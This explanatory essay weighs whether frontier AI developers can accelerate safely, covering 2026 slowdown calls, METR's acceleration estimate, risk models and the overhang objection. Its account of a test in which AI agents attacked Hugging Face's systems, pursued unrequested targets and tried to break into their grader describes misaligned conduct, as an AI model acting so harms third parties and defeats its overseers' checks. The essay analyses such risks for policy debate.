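# Can frontier AI developers accelerate safely, and does it depend on all of them being cautious?

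## Acceleration, pacing and pausing: what is disputed

A frontier developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and each tries to match or stay ahead of the others. Proposals to slow them down had appeared by 2023, and in 2026 the companies' own leaders took up the idea.

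On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined him (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reported both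 statements in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), and wrote that both companies admit that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Three dangers recur in the dispute. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Misuse is harm that people do with a model, for instance by having it plan a cyberattack or help design a biological weapon. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems; in its full form, no human takes part. It is a danger mainly because it makes loss of control more likely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that once systems build their own successors, much more depends on how well people secure and monitor them.

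In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. The first was that OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. The second was that progress had sped up since about the summer, mainly because AI had become good at building AI.

The best outside evidence on that speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it unusual access to internal data and staff. METR found that an index Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgement was that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR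 attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

These figures describe one company, and outsiders cannot fully check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat carried in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark progress showed only a twofold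 gain, and the gap between the two figures is a good reason to rely on the benchmarks.

### Which speed, and which kind of slowing

People who argue over whether AI should go "fast" often mean different things by the word. The speed of capability research is the rate at which a developer's best model improves, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The speed of release is the rate at which new models reach customers, and the speed of adoption is the rate at which people and firms start using them. A hospital that starts using a two-year-old model adds to adoption, but not to research or release. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow automated AI development if that became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that nearly all of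 them want better chatbots, better medicine and more science from AI, but they fear a runaway rate of capability research.

Acceleration here means either raising the rate at which AI capabilities advance or declining to limit that rate. Pacing means limiting the rate so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A pause halts training or deployment above some level of capability, for a set time or until a condition is met. A permanent stop has no time limit or condition for resuming.

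All four positions have adherents, though some people hold one now and would switch to another if circumstances changed. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, quoting the companies' earlier promises to halt if they could not control their systems. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

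OpenAI's proposal of 30 November does not fit neatly among these. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also ask for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Such limits cap the level of capability, whereas pacing restricts how fast it rises. A developer could reach a cap quickly and wait there, or advance slowly with no cap. Altman wants the cap to rise as confidence in safety measures grows, and if it rose on a schedule, the two kinds of limit would have much the same effect.

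A company that trains new models as fast as it can but withholds them from the public looks restrained if judged by its releases, but it is still accelerating capability research. If its own researchers use the withheld models, it may accelerate that research more than a rival that sells every model it makes.

Something close to this has happened. According to The Indian Express, the speed-up that METR measured came from unreleased models, and Anthropic completed three training runs for such models between July and October 2026. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 times the old rate rose to about 1.9 when the newest internal models were included; based on released models alone, a sceptic could still argue that the only change was a single jump.

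Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it. But thieves could still steal and misuse it, and the model could still break out of a test environment or speed up the development of its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, so no decision about release could have stopped them. The company in this example is therefore accelerating, and the remaining dangers include the two that worry Amodei most. Anthropic has conceded the point in a small way. It will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

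In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research inside the company continues and makes up some of the lost time, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay can be called a pause if we consider the single training run, or pacing if we consider the company's overall policy.

### Two readings of "accelerate safely"

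"Accelerate safely" can mean that progress stays fast but under a limit. Amodei wrote in September that even after a slowdown "progress will still seem fast". He wants the industry to improve its models more slowly than it otherwise would, starting now, and Anthropic has delayed a model accordingly. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". His limit would slow progress only if automated research sent it far past that rate. People who favour pacing can therefore disagree about whether anyone needs to slow down this year.

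The phrase can also mean that no limit on speed is necessary, provided that the safeguards are good. This view suits opponents of any slowdown, at least those who grant that the dangers are serious. Amodei does not hold it, since he says in his November essay that developers must slow down, but one passage in the essay, taken by itself, points that way. He wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, and he did not include speed among these factors.

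The two readings differ on whether safety work can speed up as much as capability research does. Suppose a proper examination of a new model takes ten weeks. If a new model arrives every six months, the developer has sixteen weeks left to fix any problems it finds. If one arrives every eight weeks, the next model is finished before the examination of the last one ends, and the backlog grows however conscientious the examiners are. The developer can then either find a faster way to examine models, which AI tools may provide, or delay the next model, which in effect limits the speed of development.

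The two readings are therefore closer than their supporters suggest. A developer that will not proceed until its checks are complete has accepted a limit, set by the checks instead of the calendar. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a rule of this type that Amodei has suggested. Under it, a model that crosses a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. The readings differ in practice in two cases. If the checks are quick and easy to pass, a conditional limit barely slows anyone. If nobody knows what a sufficient check would be, it might amount to an indefinite pause.

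### How much risk is acceptable

There is no agreed level of risk at which acceleration counts as safe. Amodei wrote that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", but did not say how small. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long opposed to building superintelligence, described expert opinion as split between a 2–20% chance and a 90%-or-higher chance that AI destroys civilisation. In remarks that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he said that engineers who disagreed in this way about a bridge would close it at once. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, but warned that his figure was very approximate and changed from day to day. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and they cover the whole course of AI development,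 not the risk that a careful developer would add.

Whether every developer must be careful depends on how likely a careless one is to cause a catastrophe. In an invented example, five careful developers work at the frontier, and each has a 0.2% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.998⁵, or just under 1%. If one of the five is instead careless and has a 5% chance, the total rises to 1 − 0.998⁴ × 0.95, or about 5.8%.

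Someone who accepts a total risk of up to 10% would accept both situations, even though the careless developer is by far the largest source of danger. With a ceiling of 1%, five careful companies are just within the limit, but four careful companies and a careless one far exceed it. With a ceiling of 0.1%, even five careful companies exceed the limit by a factor of ten. In this example, the popular claim that AI companies can move fast as long as all of them are careful is therefore true only for someone whose ceiling is between roughly 1% and 6%.

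No ceiling in this range is obviously right. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a 0.1% chance would equal eight million deaths on average, and a 10% chance 800 million, given a population of about eight billion. But Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who believes him will think that each year of delay also means more deaths. The optimistic range that Soares cites starts at 2%, which is twice the middle ceiling of 1%.

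### The argument in premises

The claim under examination runs as follows.

1. First premise: a careful enough developer can advance quickly and keep the risk from its own systems acceptably low.
2. Second premise: a catastrophe caused by any developer harms everyone, so one careless developer can make the total risk unacceptable.
3. Conclusion: acceleration is safe only if all frontier developers are cautious.
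4. Third premise: a developer that is cautious alone loses ground to its rivals and removes little of the total risk.

The conclusion does not depend on the third premise, which explains why the condition in the conclusion is hard to meet. If caution makes a company lose its position and does little for the world, each company has a reason to wait for the others. The signatories of the July letter described this problem when they wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI has made a similar complaint about its September pause in training its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it paused without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and at a "real competitive cost".

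"Caution" also needs defining, since it has three parts: safety work on each model, readiness to hold a model back, and acceptance of a slower pace. If the first premise required all three, it would nearly contradict itself, because a developer can hardly advance quickly and accept a slower pace unless "quickly" means something modest. The premise is worth testing if caution means only the first two parts. It is then an engineering claim that good safety work and readiness to withhold a bad model are enough at high speed. The third premise is mostly about accepting a slower pace.

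Caution by every developer could be necessary for safety without being sufficient. The conclusion says "only if", which people tend to hear as "if" in conversation. The five companies in the example above were all careful and still exceeded the 0.1% ceiling. That calculation was generous, because it assumed independent chances of failure and left out everyone beyond the five. Someone who steals a careful developer's model may not be careful with it. If what the whole industry considers careful practice has a flaw, every developer who follows it will reproduce that flaw. NDTV Profit notes that OpenAI now argues that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match what its makers intend, could escape human control if it were intelligent enough. If OpenAI is right, people could lose control even if every developer did its safety work properly.

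Critics attack the first of the three premises most directly. Soares rejects it because he thinks human security measures are futile against machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz rejects it because he considers Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate". Writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful building will work.

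Fewer people openly dispute the second premise. Amodei weakens it by saying that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. People who regard AI as nothing new reject the premise outright, because they think no developer could cause a catastrophe of that size.

Amodei disputes half of the third premise. He believes that one company's good practices push its competitors to adopt them, which he calls the "race to the top", so a careful developer also reduces the risk from its competitors. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further and denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does. He thinks the danger is already so great that stopping alone is rational, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for the next to stop. When Mowshowitz quoted Irving in August,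 he did not yet agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

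## When slower development lowers the risk and when it raises it

Whether a careful developer can advance quickly at an acceptable risk depends partly on how speed affects risk. Slowing down reduces some dangers and increases others, and a few definitions help distinguish them.

The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazards over a period add up to a total, H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is P = 1 − exp(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and P about 11%. P is slightly lower than H because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

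State risk builds up for as long as systems of a given capability exist, because theft, misuse or loss of control could happen in any month. Step risk comes from moving to a new level of capability, for instance by training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the simplest case, step risk depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast, so a developer that takes two years over a step instead of one runs the same step risk and twice the state risk. During a pause nobody takes a new step, but the existing models remain dangerous. Delay therefore lowers the overall risk only if people use the time to make the models, or the next step, safer.

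### Faster growth and long-run survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built an economic model of technology in general and concluded that concern for humanity's survival is usually a reason to speed development up. In their basic model each level of technology, A, has its own hazard, δ(A). The total hazard over all future time is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over the levels:

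H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

A society that moves through a level twice as fast spends half as long there and runs half the risk. People who live through an acceleration may see the hazard rise, because the more dangerous levels arrive sooner. But society would have reached those levels anyway, and it also leaves them sooner. Standing still is the worst choice in this model, because if technology stops at a level with any hazard, H grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining the world sent back to 1924 again and again. The hazard may have been lower then, but with enough replays of the past century's nuclear standoffs, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

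The result holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and fast enough for H to be finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because an extra unit of consumption matters less to richer societies and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. If a planner sets safety policy optimally, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls. Survival is possible in their main model only if a parameter γ exceeds 1, which means that the satisfaction people get from consumption has an upper limit. In their simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden leap forward of ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

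The outlook is worse if the hazard never falls. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard keeps rising with consumption. Extinction is then certain whether growth is fast or slow (in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, H is infinite), but faster growth brings it sooner.

For AI, a more important condition is that the acceleration must be balanced, meaning that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, including protective technology and policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. H is finite and humanity may survive if technology grows slowly enough, but if it outpaces the protective measures, H is infinite and the chance of survival drops to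 zero.

The AI industry looks like the counterexample if capability research speeds up while safety research and law keep their old pace, but more like the main model if AI speeds up all three equally. The theorem cannot settle the argument about pacing, because people who want to limit the pace doubt that safety work is keeping up. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took the research to mean that a pause "merely increases exposure time", but this leaves out the condition that progress be balanced. An imbalance can also be useful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses one such imbalance, differential technological development, which is Bostrom's term for delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

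Faster development can raise or lower step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. In their model, the hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). Faster development also shortens each step, so the total risk of a step is proportional to speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard and halves the time, so the step's risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the step's risk. If ζ is below 1, going faster makes the step safer. Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI, but it could well exceed 1 if developers in a hurry cut their tests short or start on the next model before they understand the last.

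Faster development lowers risk in more cases when safety policy is optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

In their revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) restate the result, saying that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate faster growth increases consumption without reducing safety. According to a passage that 2PM quotes from the revised paper, if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest rate is finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Stopping growth entirely and accelerating it without limit can therefore both be too dangerous.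 The model does not contain the facts needed to tell whether AI development is now above or below the safest rate.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer can take three capability steps within 12 months at a step risk of 3% each, or spread them over 48 months and use the extra time to reduce the step risk to 1% each. State risk is constant and the same on both paths. If it is 0.1% a month, the chance of getting through the fast path without a catastrophe is 0.97³ × 0.999¹², or 90.2%, so the total risk is 9.8%.

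| State risk per month | Fast path: 12 months, 3% per step | Slow path: 48 months, 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 0.3% | 12.0% | 16.0% |

The slow path is safer than the fast one if the state risk is below about 0.17% a month, and more dangerous if it is above that.

Published figures for state risk fall on both sides of that line. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 0.1% a year for all existential dangers of human origin, which is less than 0.01% a month and would favour the slow path. Gan starts from about 0.235% a month, which would favour the fast path. Gan's scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Both figures are based on estimates rather than measurements. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose theirs to match an often-cited estimate from 2007. Gan worked backwards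 from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the development in the scenario would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of losing control.

The example also assumes that 36 extra months reduce the step risk by two thirds. If nobody learned anything in that time and each step still carried a 3% risk, the slow path would be worse than the fast path even at the lower state risk, with a total risk of 13.0%. At the higher state risk, the 48-month path is worse however much people learn, because exposure alone would come to 13.4% even with no step risk, compared with a total of 12.0% for the fast path. But if 12 extra months cut the step risk to 1%, a 24-month path at that state risk would have a total risk of only 9.7%. How long to delay therefore depends on how quickly safety research produces results.

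### What makes a month of delay useful

Some safety knowledge comes with time, as developers watch how their released models behave, outside evaluators finish their examinations and legislators debate laws. Extra chips would hardly speed this up. If most of the knowledge that matters comes this way, almost any slowdown helps. Other safety knowledge depends on research effort, so a pause does more good if the developer moves the freed researchers and chips to safety work, though it could also move them without pausing.

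Gan assumes an even mix of the two, so a developer that paused all its research and used its chips only to serve customers would still gain safety knowledge at half the usual rate. Raising safety research from 5% to 55% of computing power, an elevenfold increase, would little more than double the usual rate. The proportions are illustrative, but they show how soon the returns on extra effort could diminish.

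The useful experiments may also need stronger models than anyone has yet built. If so, halting frontier development would prevent much of the learning that the halt was meant to allow.

Amodei thinks this was the situation in 2023, when people first called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment.

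There is good evidence for part of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, which three years ago they could mostly only imagine. But the comparison with bacteria also counts against Amodei's argument. If researchers learned little from the models of 2023 about those of 2026, they may learn little from today's models about systems that far exceed human ability.

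People who take that possibility seriously would rather save the delay for later. *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, an essay on long-term strategy, suggests a one-month pause at a later stage, which people could extend if it proved useful. By then, they would have much better AI advice on how long to wait than they can get now. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a related reason to value time at that stage. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research because human researchers are too scarce and slow, but he adds that the amount of time those systems have will still matter. With thousands of capable AI researchers working on alignment, one month could produce as much progress as many months do today.

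Each month of waiting adds risk, and it adds more when the existing model is stronger. In Gan's scenario, an extra month at the start adds about 0.002 to H, but the research done in that month removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which lowers H by about 0.115 at full speed. By the end, state risk has reached about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause then would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe, with almost no later hazard left to reduce. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A late pause is therefore worth more than an early one only if it comes before state risk climbs and allows much more productive research.

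These figures are not evidence that delay works, because Gan set the 8.3% to fit the AI Futures Project's view that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, and assumed that what researchers learn from one model protects against all later ones. The scenario is more useful for showing how much depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan caps the hazard at about 0.05 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times that. With every chip devoted to safety, bringing the risk down to the cap would take at least 17 months if research is as productive as Gan assumes, and at least 34 if it is half as productive. The developer has only 30 months if it is to finish no more than a year late, so the plan might work at the productivity Gan assumes but cannot work at half of it. Amodei's "year or two" may be enough,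 but he gives no estimate of productivity that would let anyone check.

### The overhang objection

A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain size for two years. During that time, factories keep making chips, companies keep building data centres, and researchers use small experiments to find ways to get the same ability from less computing power. When the ban expires, developers can immediately train a much larger and better designed model than any before it. They may skip the intermediate models in which people might have noticed problems while the stakes were lower.

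The reserve could be large. The computing power used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures Gan cites. If the supply of chips grew at that rate, developers would have 16 times as much computing power after two years. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed each year (an invented figure), the combined effect would be 64-fold. The jump is a problem if one large step is more dangerous than several small ones that cover the same distance.

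*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post, quotes this objection along with a variant by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano worried that if researchers hold back techniques that bring out a model's abilities, people will underestimate AI for longer, and change will be more abrupt when they find out. The post replies that closing an overhang usually means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle. Once it was widely known, companies trained their models to do it, which made them considerably more capable.

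One commenter on the post argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to close it anyway and if closing it early attracts no extra money or ideas. Another replied that nobody thinks faster progress is good in every respect, and that the claim is only that a smaller overhang offsets part of the harm.

That second, more modest version of the objection is hard to dismiss, but it has limits. Stored-up progress will rarely carry developers beyond the point they would have reached without a pause, since they would then have had the same chips and stronger models to learn from. Suppose developers pause for 12 months, then rush and make up six. Dangerous models arrive six months late. Safety researchers get 12 more months with the models that existed when the pause began, but six fewer with the stronger models that come just before the dangerous ones. The pause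 helps if a month with the stronger models is worth less than twice as much as a month with the older ones, and does harm if it is worth more. Someone who agrees with Amodei about today's models should therefore worry less about overhangs than someone who thinks the important research must wait for stronger ones.

Developers also don't have to spend the extra chips on a jump in capability. Gan considers a developer that normally devotes half its computing power to capability research and restarts a year late, after its computing power has quadrupled. It can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power and give the rest to safety. This works only if a rule keeps the developer on that path. Gan assumes the developer obeys the rule, but one in a race would be tempted to use all its computing power for capability research.

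The objection applies most strongly to a pause that covers only large training runs and ends on a fixed date with no limit on what follows. It applies less to a pause that ends in a gradual restart. Pacing keeps developers from using the reserve for as long as the limit lasts. Limits on chip production would shrink the reserve, though researchers would keep improving algorithms. A permanent stop has no planned restart, but the reserve available to anyone who broke it would grow every year. Delaying only the release of models creates the kind of gap Christiano describes, in which the public sees old models for a long time and then much stronger ones all at once.

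Carlsmith says restraint can backfire by creating overhangs, since the built-up progress may harm a society that has not adapted to it. He still wants developers and governments to build the means to slow down. Short delays create only small overhangs. If Anthropic's computing power doubles every six months, it grows by only about 17% during a six-week postponement of pre-training.

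## The case for faster development and the replies

Accelerationists believe that faster technological progress is good for people and that attempts to restrain it usually do harm. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", compared preventing life-saving AI with murder, and named the precautionary principle among his enemies. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start in 2022. Its founders argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours life and technology that capture more energy, and they want no central authority to steer the process.

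By 2026, accelerationists, who objected to a slowdown on principle, were a minority of its opponents. Noahpinion's *Roundup #88* lists four other groups: the Trump administration, investors, people worried about China, and progressives who had convinced themselves that AI did not work. But the accelerationists have the most developed arguments against slowing down.

### Lives and growth lost to delay

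About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths. A one-year delay would then result in about 30 million more deaths. If we count only the deaths of people now alive, and count them equally, the delay prevents more expected deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% may well believe that a year of safety work could achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% can't, because the entire risk is then smaller than the reduction needed.

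The usual reply is that people could still use today's models if frontier development slowed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that businesses could keep finding uses for them, and argues that today's models alone could transform science and medicine. Firms have room to use AI more, since generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis research cited in The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026). Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most corporate customers do not use the newest models anyway. This answers the worry about office productivity better than the worry about disease, because if a cure needs a stronger model than any that exists,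 patients have to wait for that model.

The economist Tyler Cowen is sympathetic to fast progress, but his own forecasts suggest that delay would reduce incomes only slightly. Cowen (2025) argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and that many of them, including government, will adopt AI slowly. In a 2026 keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. If that is right, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 0.5% lower than otherwise.

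At the other extreme, Noahpinion reports a public bet in which several people in the AI industry forecast growth of 15% a year. At that rate, a year's delay would leave incomes about 11% lower. But AI that can make the economy grow seven times as fast as usual can probably also do far more damage if it goes wrong. Delay therefore reduces incomes most when the danger is greatest, so the lost income and the danger have to be weighed together.

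### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does this weighing in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can run it for as long as it likes and then stop. Another year makes the survivors richer, but it also puts everyone's life at stake, and a richer life is more to lose. The best time to stop is when

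u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

where c is consumption, u(c) is the satisfaction that people get from it, u′(c) is the satisfaction from a little more, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten times what they consume in it.

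How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer and also appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then grows 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start.

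The acceptable risk is higher if AI also helps people live longer. In another version of the model, society accepts a one-time chance of extinction in return for permanently higher growth. With γ at 2 or 3, the highest acceptable chance is roughly 2–5%. If AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which increases life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable chance rises to about 25–30%. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not lose value in the same way. Longer lives are also the same kind of good that extinction would destroy, so a large gain in life expectancy can offset a large risk of extinction.

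Jones therefore gives little support to the case for speed based on growth alone, unless γ is close to 1. Cowen's forecast weakens that case further. If AI adds only half a percentage point to growth and people value a year of life at six times their consumption, the yearly risk has to stay below about 0.08% for the gain to be worthwhile. Possible medical advances are a much stronger argument for speed, but they are also harder to predict.

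The main objection to the model is that it only lets society run AI or stop it. It leaves out slowing down, as well as safety research that could make each year less dangerous than the last. Jones addressed part of this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified even without counting future generations. The model also assumes a single planner who weighs everyone's gains against everyone's risks. A company keeps much of the profit from faster development while the whole world shares the danger, so it will accept more risk than Jones's planner would.

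### When to build superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most radical version of the medical argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die of something and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

In his simplest calculation, he compares the 40 or so years an average person has left with the roughly 1,400 years people could expect if their yearly risk of death stayed as low as a healthy young adult's. On these figures, building superintelligence lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

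That compares building now with never building. If safety research lowers the danger over time, waiting may be better than either. Call the current chance of catastrophe P and suppose that research reduces it at a rate k per year. Treat the 40 remaining years as a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying. Each year of waiting then costs 2.5% of people their chance at a much longer life, but that chance was only worth having if the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

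k × P > 0.025 × (1 − P)

The table applies this simplified rule to invented numbers. The rule leaves out the ordinary years people live while they wait, which are few compared with 1,400.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% of its level | no delay | no delay | no delay | 11 years |
| About 10% of its level | no delay | no delay | 9 years | 14 years |
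| About 63% of its level | 8 months | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years |

Long delays make sense when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough. The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. At today's worldwide rate of about 0.8% a year, the nine-year delay in the table becomes about 19 years, although assuming a constant rate becomes less realistic as the population ages.

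Bostrom's models also account for discounting of the future, differences in quality of life and extra weight for the worst off. That extra weight favours speed, because old and ill people lose most by waiting. For many settings of the models, he recommends moving quickly until a system is capable enough, then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because researchers can learn most about a system's dangers once they have it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

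Bostrom's new paper counts only the interests of people alive now, and its conclusions depend mostly on that choice. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted future people too, and found that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because he presents the new one as an account of what is good for existing people. But anyone who cares whether humanity has descendants can't take the new paper's delays as advice on what to do.

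The 1,400-year figure is also a guess about what a well-behaved superintelligence would achieve. If superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years, the break-even chance of catastrophe would be 50% rather than 97%. And if specialised medical AI could extend lives without general superintelligence, patients would have less reason to accept the risk. The late pause also requires a developer to stop when its lead is most valuable and rivals have the strongest reason to continue.

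### Whether the danger is exaggerated

All of these calculations assume that the danger is real. Andreessen rejected that assumption in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error because, he argued, AI is not alive and does not want anything. Two long-standing defenders of technology make a more careful version of this argument in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They find little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and they expect the new risks to look much like old ones. But they accept that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

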